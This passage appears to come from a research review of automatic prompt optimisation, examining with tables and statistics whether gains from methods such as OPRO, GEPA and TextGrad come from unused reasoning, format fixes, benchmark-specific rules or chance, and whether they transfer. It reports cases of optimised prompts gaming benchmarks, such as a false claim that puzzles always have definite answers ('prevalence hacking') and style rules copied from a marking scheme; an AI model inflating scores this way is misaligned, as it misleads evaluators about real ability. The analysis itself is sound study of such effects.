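On GSM8K, PaLM 2-L, which had no instruction training, scored 34.0% with an empty string and 80.2% with OPRO's best prompt. Most likely, the model usually answered immediately with the empty string and reasoned first with the better prompts. The training scores that Yang and colleagues report support this. The prompt "The answer is" leaves no room for working, but it scored 33.3%, about the same as the empty string's 32.2%. If the model had usually reasoned with the empty string, "The answer is" should have lowered its score.

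Wang and Zhou (2024) found the same weakness in the same model and removed most of it without changing the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, they gave PaLM 2-L each GSM8K question with no instruction, and it scored 34.8% when it always chose the most likely next token. They then started ten responses to each question, one from each of the ten most likely first tokens, and let the model continue each response normally.

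One question asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second one costs 60% of that. The normal response was just "$60.00", which is wrong. A less likely first token led to a response that multiplied 16 by 5, subtracted the discount on eight glasses and got the correct answer, $64.

To choose among the ten responses, Wang and Zhou measured how confident the model was in each final answer. For every token in the answer *A*, they took the probability of the most likely token minus that of the runner-up, and averaged the differences:

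$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \left( p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)} \right)$$

The confidence was 0.029 for "$60.00" and 0.994 for the reasoned answer. On the first 100 questions, 88% of the most confident responses contained reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% that the instruction-trained version of the model scored. Having ten attempts explains only a small part of the rise, because a majority vote over ten ordinary random responses gave 40.6%.

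This method used no instructions and gained 28 points, about three fifths as much as OPRO's best prompt. The reasoning was already among the model's likely responses, so most of OPRO's gain over the empty string looks like ability the model had but did not use.

The responses would show whether reasoning explains the gain, but Yang and colleagues do not report their length or form. If reasoning does explain it, the responses should be a few tokens long under the empty string and much longer under "Take a deep breath", and nearly all the newly correct answers should include working. The gain should also disappear if the model has to answer immediately after the winning prompt. Counting the responses that include working under each prompt would show whether the 8.4-point gain over "Let's think step by step." came from reasoning on more questions or from better reasoning.

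Han and Kim provide some of this evidence for a recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Their seed prompt for HotpotQA required a single JSON object and nothing else. That instruction remained in nearly all the optimised prompts, but the model often wrote out reasoning before the object. The table gives results with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

| | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
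| Responses with reasoning before the object (%) | 2.7 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 25.7 |
| 90th percentile of response length (tokens) | 85 | 303 | 355 | 235 |
| Exactly correct answers (%) | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |

The optimisers rank the same way on all three measures. In another set of runs, Han and Kim gave zero to any response that broke the format or another stated requirement. GEPA's and TextGrad's prompts then led to far more valid JSON, but the share of correct answers was 6 points lower with GEPA and 14 points lower with TextGrad.

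Reasoning is probably not the whole cause, though. On SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is a short phrase from a given passage, exact matches rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%. Such questions need little reasoning, and no response hit the 200-token limit before reaching an answer. Exact matching gives no credit to a right answer with extra words, so much of that gain may come from shorter answers. Part of the gain on HotpotQA could also come from this change in format.

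Response length is also an imperfect sign of reasoning. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) sorted the steps in models' responses by type before and after prompt optimisation. The total number of steps fell, mainly because the original prompts included irrelevant instructions, such as "answer like Shakespeare", that padded the responses. But on mathematics problems, the responses contained more calculation and logical reasoning after optimisation.

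### Training on wrong answers

A search could also raise scores by learning from the particular questions used in it. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* by giving wrong answers to the optimiser model.

They were examining the analogy behind ProTeGi and TextGrad, which treat written criticism as a gradient. Write *p* for the prompt, *ŷ* for the response and *L* for its evaluation. In ordinary training, the chain rule gives the effect of the prompt on the evaluation:

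$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial p}$$

The text version replaces each factor with a request to a language model. The model first suggests ways to improve the response, then suggests changes to the prompt that would produce the improved response, and finally rewrites the prompt. If this worked like a gradient, wrong answers would push the prompt in the wrong direction and accuracy would fall.

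Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every role. Their tasks were GPQA Diamond and two from Big-Bench Extra Hard, the harder successor to Big-Bench Hard. In Web of Lies, the model works out which of three people tell the truth, and in Multistep Arithmetic it calculates with newly defined operators. Each search went once through 30 training questions, three at a time. In the unvalidated settings, every new prompt replaced the old one. In the validated settings, the program wrote three candidates per step and accepted the best only if it beat the old prompt on 50 validation questions. They ran each unvalidated setting 30 times and each validated setting 5 times.

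To create the wrong answers, the researchers chose the next option for GPQA, made up a random answer for Web of Lies, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 for Multistep Arithmetic. Each question always had the same wrong answer. The researchers tried both the three-request procedure and a simpler one in which the model rewrites the prompt directly from the evaluations.

Wrong answers did not significantly lower test accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons. The smallest *p*-value was 0.198, well above the corrected threshold of 0.0125.

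The strength of this null result depends on statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. Melcer and colleagues calculated the power to detect a drop in accuracy of 0.8 standard deviations across runs, which is conventionally a large effect. Each unvalidated comparison had a 79% chance of detecting such a drop, but each validated one had only a 12% chance. With two of each kind per task, the chance that at least one would detect it was 96%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect present in every setting, though the validated runs add very little to that evidence. Smaller effects remain possible, because an unvalidated comparison would miss a drop of half a standard deviation more often than not.

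A longer experiment by Melcer and colleagues gives further evidence that the prompts were not storing particular answers. Accuracy on the same 30 training questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. When the training answers were consistently wrong, the model did not learn to reproduce them, whereas a model whose weights were trained on those answers eventually would.

In the unvalidated runs, leaving the answers out lowered accuracy on Web of Lies (*p*-values of about 0.002 or less) but not on the other tasks. Having no answers may have been worse than having wrong ones because even a wrong answer shows what kind of answer the task requires. Correct answers may matter more for choosing a prompt than for writing one. In an exploratory test on Multistep Arithmetic, wrong validation answers lowered accuracy when the training answers were also wrong (*p* = 0.024).

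On GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic, a request to improve the prompt's "output quality and accuracy" raised the model's score significantly, even though it included no questions or other data. A request to rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning had no significant effect. Searches that used questions and feedback did better than the request for improvement without data on Multistep Arithmetic and, in the unvalidated runs, on Web of Lies.

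Melcer and colleagues conclude that these searches mostly add general advice about format and method, typically to reason in steps, avoid answering "unknown", or keep the response within the 5,000-token limit. Advice to reason helps the model use ability it already has, while advice on length and layout helps the marking program find an answer.

The result may not extend to tasks where the correct answers contain facts the model needs. In Yang and Shi's tasks with hidden rules, for example, a wrong queue name in the feedback would presumably end up in the prompt and lead to wrong answers on the test.

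### A prompt that ruled out "unknown"

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies scored well largely because it contained a false statement that ruled out "unknown" as an answer. "Unknown" is correct when the clues do not settle whether a person is lying, but this is uncommon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was usually wrong when it gave that answer.

The prompt was long, with eight main sections. Melcer and colleagues tested each section alone and also removed each in turn, and the third stood out. It contained an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely and a claim that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The researchers call this prevalence hacking, because the instruction gives up the rare answer, "unknown", to do better on the common ones.

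They also traced the claim to a mistake by the critic, which in this run was a language model that judged the responses without seeing the correct answers. At one step, the scorer model had answered "unknown" throughout. The critic wrote that in one puzzle all three people told the truth, although the clues left one of them undetermined. The comments on the prompt then turned this mistake into a general rule, and later rewrites made the rule stronger.

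In runs where the feedback included the correct answers, some of those answers were "unknown", so the prompts contained milder advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up. That advice was accurate, but the model often followed it only partly and still gave up early.

The false rule gives the model the information that "unknown" is rarely correct on this benchmark. It may also bring out unused ability by keeping the model working on a puzzle it can solve. Guessing alone would help little, since three blind guesses between lying and telling the truth are all correct only one time in eight. A test set in which half the answers are "unknown" would help separate the two effects. A gain that came only from avoiding "unknown" would become a loss there, but better deduction would still help with the solvable puzzles.

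Trying more prompts made such finds more likely. Melcer and colleagues repeated the search in this setting with one to five candidates per step. With five, accuracy was significantly higher than without validation (*p* = 0.0014). With one candidate, which the program could only accept or reject, accuracy did not improve significantly (*p* = 0.44). Validation therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving the search more chances to find a strong prompt, and less by blocking bad ones.

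### Missing knowledge, cut-off responses and format errors

Yang and Li divide headroom into three kinds according to what holds the score down. Knowledge headroom comes from facts or skills the model lacks. Physical headroom comes from length limits, which can cut off a response before the answer. Protocol headroom comes from mistakes in following the instructions or the required format. They argue that prompt optimisation can reduce only protocol headroom.

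To test physical headroom, they limited responses to 150 tokens. The score fell to 0.15, the lowest the marking program gives, and none of the six prompts or search methods they tried raised it. Their evidence on knowledge is the null results on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, GEPA wrote specialist rules into its prompt, including conventions for SMILES, a text notation for molecules. The rules did not help on the held-out questions, perhaps because few of those questions needed them.

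The division is useful for diagnosing a low score, but the claim that prompts can't help with the first two kinds is too strong. A prompt can supply missing knowledge when many questions depend on the same facts, as in GEPA's experiment with AMD chips and Yang and Shi's tasks with hidden rules.

A prompt can also reduce cut-off responses if the limit is less severe. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved on competition mathematics partly because it finished more of its answers, and Melcer and colleagues found that searches sometimes add advice to be concise. But a search can also make the problem worse. Han and Kim ran their HotpotQA searches with a limit of 200 tokens, and 47% of the responses to MIPROv2's prompts stopped before giving an answer. When they raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the share of exactly correct answers from the same prompts rose from 40.6% to 63.9%, and MIPROv2 went from the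 weakest of the three optimisers to the strongest.

Cut-off responses and format errors belong with the answers that the marking missed, if the model could have produced the right one. But a format error can also hide reasoning ability, as the reversed fields in GEPA's seed prompt did for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The three kinds also don't cover PaLM 2-L with the empty string as its instruction, which had the knowledge and the space to reason but rarely reasoned. Yang and Li studied models that reason by default, so little of this kind of headroom remained.

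### Removing the marking rules from a prompt

Yang and Li could measure how much of GEPA's gain with gpt-6 on financial analysis came from one part of the prompt. The winning prompt included a block of style rules that matched the marking scheme. The rules required an executive summary based on one of two templates, and metrics listed under specified names, with a warning that violations would lead to "scoring failure". GEPA had no copy of the marking scheme, but the feedback it received gave a separate result for each part of the score, and the optimiser model inferred the rules from the failures.

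Yang and Li deleted this block and tested the rest of the prompt on the same 20 held-out questions.

| Prompt | Total score | Accuracy part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | .704 | about .41 |
| GEPA's prompt without the style rules | .809 | .617 |
| GEPA's full prompt | .844 | .687 |

Without the style rules, the gain fell from .14 to .105. Yang and Li attribute the remaining gain to clearer instructions about accounting terms and the order of the calculations.

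The figures fit a total score that weights accuracy and format about equally. If so, the format score was already perfect under the seed prompt, and the whole gain came from accuracy. Even the style rules raised the accuracy score, presumably because it includes checks on the summary's wording. The marking program would then have scored a sound analysis as less accurate because its summary didn't fit a template.

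The .035 gain clearly came from information about the benchmark, since an analyst reading the report would not care which template it followed. The .105 gain is harder to classify. If gpt-6 had been making accounting mistakes, the new instructions brought out ability it already had. But if it had been using a different, equally valid order or definition, the instructions only specified which answer the benchmark expected. Testing the prompt on financial questions from another source would help distinguish these two explanations.

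The split is also approximate. Removing the style rules lowered accuracy by .07, equivalent to 1.4 questions out of 20. Other parts of the prompt may also have contained marking rules, in which case the .105 attributed to clearer instructions is too high.

### Which edits go with gains

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns across many searches. They collected the successive prompts from runs with five models on 11 benchmarks and recorded how accuracy changed with each edit. Their main analysis covers 2,095 edits made by MIPROv2.

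To describe the edits, Gong and Wen had GPT-4o rate each prompt from 1 to 10 on qualities such as clarity, and used a program to count features of the text and search for stock phrases that the optimiser had added. For each type of edit, they compared the change in accuracy for prompts with and without it. They weighted the data so that the two groups had similar starting prompts, for example in length, number of worked examples and room for improvement.

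Four associations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The table gives the difference in accuracy change, in percentage points, between steps with the edit and steps without it.

| Edit | Task | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or repetitive material | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 |
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 |
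| Adding reminders such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic | −10.3 |
| Adding requests to be brief or simple | True-or-false expressions and coin flips | −8.3 |

The brevity result agrees with the evidence on reasoning. Both tasks require the model to keep track of several steps, and asking for a short answer may lead it to skip them. The losses were similar, at 9.9 and 7.1 points. Encouraging the model to monitor its reasoning may have the opposite effect, bringing out steps it would otherwise omit.

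The arithmetic result is weaker evidence than it looks. Before weighting, the difference was 27.7 points on MultiArith but only 1.9 on GSM8K, where 14 edits added such reminders. Average accuracy on the two sets was already 97%, so almost any effect of an edit had to be negative. Optimisers may also add reminders when a search is going badly, which would link reminders to poor results even if they did no harm.

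Gong and Wen present all four results as associations, not causes, and some of their supporting evidence is inconsistent. They use word count as a proxy for irrelevant material, but on the letter-joining task longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points and irrelevant material with a loss of 6.0. They also combined the associations into a score to predict which kinds of task would benefit from optimisation, but it did worse than chance on kinds of task left out of the analysis.

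They also checked that asking for reasoning does not itself harm arithmetic. On 25 GSM8K questions, a small Qwen model scored 28% with a plain prompt and 60% when the prompt included explicit steps and a marker for the final answer. The longer prompt may have improved both the model's reasoning and the marking program's ability to find the answer.

### The Star Trek prompt

Some winning prompts have no obvious connection to the task. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) had three open models optimise their own prompts for GSM8K. Each optimised prompt consisted of a system message and an opening for the answer. In the best-known one, from Llama 2 70B, the system message told the model to plot a course through turbulence and find the source of an anomaly, and the answer opened with "Captain's Log, Stardate". Battle and Gollapudi suggest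 that an affinity for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

Their evaluation does not support this. With the prompt, the model scored 66% on the 50 questions used in the search but 52% on 50 others. It scored 60% on those other questions with no system message.

The other prompts were often just as strange. One for Llama 2 70B described a president's adviser whose life depended on the answer. One for Mistral 7B gave instructions for deciding whether the sum of two numbers is odd or even. One for Llama 2 13B gave the solution to 2*x* + 3 = 7 as 4, when it is 2. With that prompt, the model still got five of ten evaluation questions right, one more than with no system message.

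All the searches used a template that already included four worked examples and a line beginning "Let's think step by step". Battle and Gollapudi also tested a template without that line, so the effect of reasoning can be compared with that of the optimised message. The table gives percentage accuracy on the same 100 evaluation questions.

| Model | No reasoning, no message | Reasoning, no message | Reasoning, optimised message |
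|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 35 | 39 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7 | 47 | 46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 18 | 63 | 60 |

The line that introduced reasoning added 26 to 45 points. Replacing an empty system message with an optimised one changed the score by between −3 and +4 points. Across the 12 combinations of model and number of questions, the optimised message did better than the empty one in three, equally well in three and worse in six.

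Chance is therefore the best explanation for the strange winners. The template had already prompted the model to reason, so the candidates probably differed little in quality, and with 10 to 100 questions luck could decide which one scored highest. The same may be true of the date string that Promptbreeder selected for SVAMP. An odd prompt can have a real effect when it changes whether the model reasons, as "SOLUTION" seems to have done for PaLM 2-L, but its subject matter is then irrelevant.

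On the 100 questions used in the largest search, Llama 2 70B scored 61% with the optimised prompt and 39% with the best hand-written one. Selection noise is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap on that many questions. Battle and Gollapudi do not give a score for those questions without a system message, so the optimised prompt may have raised the score or the hand-written one may have lowered it.

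## Whether gains carry over to other questions, models and tasks

Reading a winning prompt often leaves it unclear whether the prompt draws out a general ability or only suits one benchmark. A transfer test gives further evidence. Researchers take the finished prompt and run it, without any more searching, on different questions or a different model. Write *S*<sub>M</sub>(*p*, *D*) for the score of model *M* with prompt *p* on questions *D*. The gain that carries over to a new model *M′* or new questions *D′* is

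$$S_{M'}(p^*, D') - S_{M'}(p_0, D')$$

Both scores have to come from the new setting, because the baseline prompt may also do better or worse there. Where a gain should carry over depends on its source:

| Source of the gain | New questions, same benchmark | Another dataset for the same skill | The wider task | Another model, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability the model had but did not use | Yes | Yes | Yes | If that model also leaves it unused |
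| Answers the marking had missed | Yes | If the format and marking are similar | No | If that model makes the same format mistakes |
| Information about the benchmark | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| Luck, or memorised training questions | No | No | No | No |

A gain on enough new questions from the same benchmark rules out luck and memorised items as explanations, but little else. A prompt with the rule that three "L" commands always draw a triangle would still improve scores on those questions, but probably not on a second dataset. A benchmark is meant to represent a wider task, as chess puzzles represent playing chess, and a gain on the wider task is ability that someone can use.

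If an optimised prompt doesn't help another model, that shows only that its wording suited the first one. The second model may already do what the prompt asks, as reasoning models work step by step without being told to, or it may respond differently to the same words. A prompt that does help another model may still be tuned to the benchmark, since the triangle rule would help any model that can follow it.

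### OPRO's prompts on other arithmetic problems

Yang and colleagues took prompts that OPRO had found on GSM8K and tested them on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, and AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The best baseline is the highest-scoring of the same four baselines as before in each row.

| Scorer model | Dataset | Best baseline | OPRO's GSM8K prompt | Gain (points) |
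|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | GSM8K | 71.8 | 80.2 | 8.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | MultiArith | 87.5 | 95.3 | 7.8 |
| PaLM 2-L | AQuA | 48.4 | 54.3 | 5.9 |
| text-bison | GSM8K | 65.6 | 64.4 | −1.2 |
| text-bison | MultiArith | 93.7 | 96.8 | 3.1 |
| text-bison | AQuA | 33.5 | 37.8 | 4.3 |

On PaLM 2-L, "Take a deep breath" also beat "Let's think step by step." on both new datasets, by 9.6 points on MultiArith and 9.4 on AQuA. Selection noise can't explain these gains, because the search never used those questions. The MultiArith gain is too large to be chance, given the dataset's 600 questions. The AQuA result is weaker because it rests on only 254 questions. If the two prompts disagreed on 30% of them, the standard error would be 3.4 points.

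The text-bison results are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues give no transfer results for the prompt that scored 68.5% on GSM8K. The table shows a different prompt, which did not beat the best baseline on GSM8K, so there was no such gain to carry over. Its lead on AQuA is 11 questions, which could easily be chance. The best baseline there was the empty string, so none of the three phrases written by hand or found by earlier searches helped text-bison with these questions.

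Both new datasets, like GSM8K, consist of short mathematical problems with one correct answer, so a prompt that merely makes PaLM 2-L write out its working should help on all three. AQuA differs more from GSM8K, because the model has to pick an option instead of giving a number. The gain there is some evidence that the prompt's benefit isn't limited to GSM8K's answer format. The PaLM 2-L results support the view that OPRO's prompt brought out reasoning the model could already do, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of mathematical problems.

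### Harder versions of the same puzzles

Gong and Wen say that prompts that do best on one benchmark often fail on another. *TextReg* tested this with two puzzle types from Big-Bench Hard. In one, the model works out the order of several objects from clues, and in the other it tracks objects that people swap. The prompt searches used puzzles with three objects, and the transfer tests used five or seven.

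Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions during the search, and GPT-4o wrote the prompts. TextGrad raised Qwen's accuracy on new three-object puzzles from 91.0% to 92.2% for ordering and from 84.5% to 89.8% for tracking. The next table gives the average accuracy (%) of four other small models on the harder puzzles. The first column of scores is for a fixed prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Puzzles | Fixed prompt | OPRO | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | TextReg |
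|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 55.2 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 49.8 | 56.9 |
| Ordering seven objects | 49.3 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking five objects | 56.5 | 59.7 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| Tracking seven objects | 52.0 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 57.7 | 64.1 |

OPRO, MIPROv2 and TextGrad all did better than the fixed prompt on tracking and worse on ordering. The paper attributes the failures to narrow rules. In a counting task, for example, a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables applies to very few questions, while advice to list every item before giving the total applies to any of them. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens during the search. On seven-object puzzles, two of the models averaged 42.0% with the seed prompt and 39.8% with the final one.

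The paper's own method, also called TextReg, discards feedback that looks specific to a few examples. Its prompts scored about 2 points lower than TextGrad's on three-object puzzles but higher on all the harder ones, as one would expect if part of TextGrad's gain was specific to the puzzles used in the search.

However, these tests changed the model and the puzzles at the same time, so a failure could come from either. The model can matter more than the questions. For example, TextGrad's prompts, optimised on GSM8K, scored within about a point of the fixed prompt on SVAMP and MultiArith with three of the four models, but about 10 points lower on both datasets with the fourth, Phi-3.5-mini. Tests on Phi-3.5-mini alone might therefore have made the prompts look overfitted to GSM8K.

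### Prompts moved to another model

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with Qwen3 8B, then used the resulting prompts unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini on the same tasks. The table compares the gains from these prompts with the gains from running GEPA directly on GPT-4.1 mini, both in points over the unoptimised program.

| Benchmark | Prompts from Qwen3 8B | Prompts from GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 27.7 | 31.0 |
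| PUPA | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| HoVer | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| AIME-2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| IFBench | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | 9.0 | 12.2 |

About three quarters of the average gain carried over. The transferred prompts beat those that MIPROv2 and TextGrad found directly on GPT-4.1 mini, which gained 5.6 and 6.1 points. But more than half of the transferred gain comes from HotpotQA, and on the two mathematics benchmarks only about a quarter of the direct gain carried over. This difference may be because the programs for HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA give the model an unusual role, such as writing a search query for another part of the program. A clear description of that role helps any model, whereas neither model needs a description of what a mathematics problem requires.

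These results show that most of GEPA's gain did not depend on quirks of Qwen3 8B, but not that the gain would survive on other benchmarks. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) conflates these two questions. It reports moving prompts for questions about images from the three models they were optimised on to a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. Each beat a prompt that TextGrad had found directly on that model, by 1.2 to 2.8 points on average over eight benchmarks. The paper presents this as an answer to the concern that the search had overfitted to its datasets. But the benchmarks stayed the same, so a prompt that described their peculiarities would also have done well on the fourth model.

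Other studies found weaker transfer between models. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 for five Big-Bench Hard tasks usually also helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the initial prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) reports limited success from exchanging optimised prompts between models when the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another. On average, a model gave the same answer to 90.4% of the questions with another model's prompt as with its own baseline prompt, which left little room for a gain.

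### Chess prompts on seven other models

Lesort and colleagues' chess study includes the broadest test of this kind. They took the prompt with the highest test accuracy in any single run from each of seven models and tried it on the other seven models. They tested prompts on GPT-5.6 Luna but took none from it, because its best prompt was the unchanged seed.

Of the 49 pairs, 31 improved, 16 got worse and 2 stayed the same. Seven of the improvements came from the prompt for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, which raised every other model's score by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points. The smallest of these gains is a single puzzle out of 559, but the largest took DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average of the best search run on DeepSeek itself. Without Jev's prompt, 24 pairs improved and 16 got worse, which is not far from an even split.

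The prompt that produced the largest gain on the model it was optimised for, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the scores of five of the other seven models. The methods that worked best on Flash Lite all added worked examples, but adding examples lowered the scores of four other models, even when the examples were those models' own correct answers. Jev's prompt may transfer better because Jev can only choose from a list of legal moves. Advice about output format could not raise its score, so a prompt could score higher during the search only by helping Jev choose better moves.

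*APO-DD* (2026) found a similar contrast in a task of sorting chat messages into separate conversations. With Qwen3.5-9B, a prompt that presented the chat differently gave the best results. With Gemma-4-12B, the same prompt did worse than the seed prompt in most settings, while a prompt with more detailed task instructions usually still helped.

A large gain on one model is therefore a poor guide to whether a prompt will help another. Flash Lite's gain could still be real even though its prompt failed on other models. The examples may have brought out ability in Flash Lite that other models already used, or that a different prompt would have brought out in them. Jev's successes don't prove better chess either, because all the models were tested on the same puzzles. Lesort and colleagues also picked the prompts by their scores on those puzzles, which slightly favours the prompts on any model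 that tends to solve the same ones.

### From chess puzzles to chess games

To find out whether the prompts improved play in general, Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The models played from ten starts, which were the normal starting position as White, the same position as Black, and eight common openings. Each game lasted at most ten moves by the model and ended early if a move was illegal. The researchers ran each start three times with the seed prompt and three times with the best optimised prompt.

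They measured the quality of each legal move by its regret, the difference between Stockfish's valuation of the best available move and of the move the model played:

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{best move}) - V(\text{model's move})$$

The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn. A queen is worth about 900 centipawns. Unlike the puzzle score, regret gives a model partial credit for a good move that isn't the best.

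| | Flash Lite, seed | Flash Lite, optimised | DeepSeek, seed | DeepSeek, optimised | Qwen, seed | Qwen, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 56 | 53 | 4,608 | 4,517 | 7,094 | 7,030 |
| Median regret | 8 | 8 | 47 | 33 | 71 | 48 |
| Games lost by checkmate, of 30 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 9 |

Mean regret fell by 6% for Flash Lite, 2% for DeepSeek and 1% for Qwen, but none of these changes was statistically significant. With three runs per prompt and the variation between them, regret would have had to fall by about 36% for DeepSeek and 61% for Qwen to be significant in a one-sided Welch test. Their means are so high and unstable because allowing a forced checkmate adds far more regret than losing a queen, so a few blunders outweigh all the other moves. The medians and the number of checkmates both improved, but with 30 games per prompt the difference in checkmates could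 be due to chance.

The result for Flash Lite is more informative because its regret varied much less. A fall of about 8 centipawns, or 14%, would have been significant. The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash had a mean regret of 18 centipawns, 38 lower than Flash Lite's. On the puzzles, the best search had closed about a quarter of the gap between the two models. If play had improved in proportion, regret would have fallen by about 10 centipawns, and the test would have been only slightly more likely than not to detect it. The measured fall was 3 centipawns, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that less than a proportional share of the gain carried over.

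The gain is likely to be smaller in games. Advice to look for checks and captures suits puzzles, which always contain a winning tactic, much better than openings, where most positions don't have one. Flash Lite also attempted more illegal moves with the optimised prompt (10 out of 267, compared with 5 out of 278), and regret does not include these.

On the long puzzles, lower regret shows that the models found better moves even when they missed the reference solution. Flash Lite's median regret fell from 1,059 to 568 centipawns and DeepSeek's from 5,723 to 1,935, though Qwen's did not change. So the prompts probably brought out some tactical skill, but it is unclear how much of that skill helps in a game.

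### A gain that transfer does not explain

The more a new setting differs from the old one, the better a transfer test can show whether a gain came from ability the model wasn't using or from tuning to the old setting. GEPA's gain on HotpotQA carried over almost completely from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 mini, but the benchmark was the same, so the gain could still have come from either unused ability or tuning.

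The HotpotQA program searches Wikipedia twice. The seed prompt for the second search told the model only to write a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 mini explains that the first search often covers only one part of the question, and that the new query should look for a connected article that is still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

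A competent researcher would do this without being told. The model may have had the skill but not used it because the seed prompt never explained what the query was for. But the advice also describes how HotpotQA built its questions, which require facts from more than one article. On a question that a single article answers, the advice could make the model search for information it doesn't need.

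A better test would use questions from real users, some of which need one article and some several, and compare the gains on the two groups. If the prompt helped with questions that need several articles and did no harm on the rest, the model would have learned when to search further. If it helped with one group and harmed the other, at least part of the HotpotQA gain would depend on the benchmark's mix of questions. A second dataset of questions built from several Wikipedia articles would not settle the matter, because the prompt's advice would fit that dataset equally well.

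## Prompt search in model rankings and capability evaluations

A gain can matter even when it doesn't carry over to other tasks, because people act on benchmark scores. Companies use them to choose between models, and changing the prompt can change which model ranks first. Safety evaluators use them to judge how much harm a model could help someone do, so a poor prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless.

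### Five kinds of prompt on the HELM benchmarks

Public leaderboards usually test every model with the same prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much this affects the results. They used HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), an established framework for running many benchmarks in a standard way. They tested six models with five kinds of prompt on seven of its benchmarks, four of them medical. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the benchmarks.

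| Prompt | All six models | o3 Mini alone |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard instruction | 60.5 | 70.9 |
| The same instruction in a structured template | 61.4 | 73.2 |
| The template with a request for reasoning | 66.2 | 72.7 |
| The same, with worked examples from random search | 66.5 | 73.1 |
| The same, with instructions and examples from MIPROv2 | 66.2 | 73.1 |

Using the best of these prompts for each model raises the average by 6.1 points over HELM's instruction. The 6% in the abstract means percentage points; the relative gain is 10%. The template added 0.9 points and the request for reasoning added 4.8. Search accounts for at most the remaining 0.4, and part of that comes from choosing each model's best prompt by its test score.

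A comparison on MedCalc-Bench, where the model calculates a value from a patient's notes, also supports the role of reasoning. Aali and colleagues tested prompts that differed only in whether they asked for reasoning, and Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without the request and 21.7% with it. The request adds only 26 tokens to the template, while the prompts from the two searches are about 1,600 tokens longer.

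OpenAI's o3 Mini, the only one of the six that reasons by default, gained 2.3 points on average, all of them from the template. But on GPQA, the template alone raised its score from 57.6% to 66.6%. The template also raised Llama 3.3 70B's GPQA score from 40.4% to 55.8%, and the request for reasoning added nothing more. The template contains no science, so both models had probably lost marks under HELM's plain prompt for the form of their answers.

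Prompt search raised some scores and lowered others. On a test of following instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with a plain request to reason and 78.8% with MIPROv2's prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions, and Llama scored 56.5% with its prompt, 12 points lower than with the plain request. GEPA was tested only on these two tests, and four of the six models scored lower on MMLU-Pro with its prompts than with the plain request.

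### Which changes of rank are real

Aali and colleagues report that the ranking of the six models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. Their tables show that 13 of the 105 model pairs (15 per benchmark) changed order. Asking for reasoning was enough to reverse ten pairs, on the same five benchmarks, so an evaluator who wanted a fairer ranking could have got most of the change without a prompt search.

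Some of these reversals mean little. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points under HELM's prompt and trailed it by 2.2 points under the best prompts. If two models' results differ on 20% of 1,000 questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, so neither lead is clear. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini led Claude by 13 points under HELM's prompt and trailed it by 0.6 points under the best prompts. Noise can't explain the loss of a 13-point lead, but Claude took first place by only six questions.

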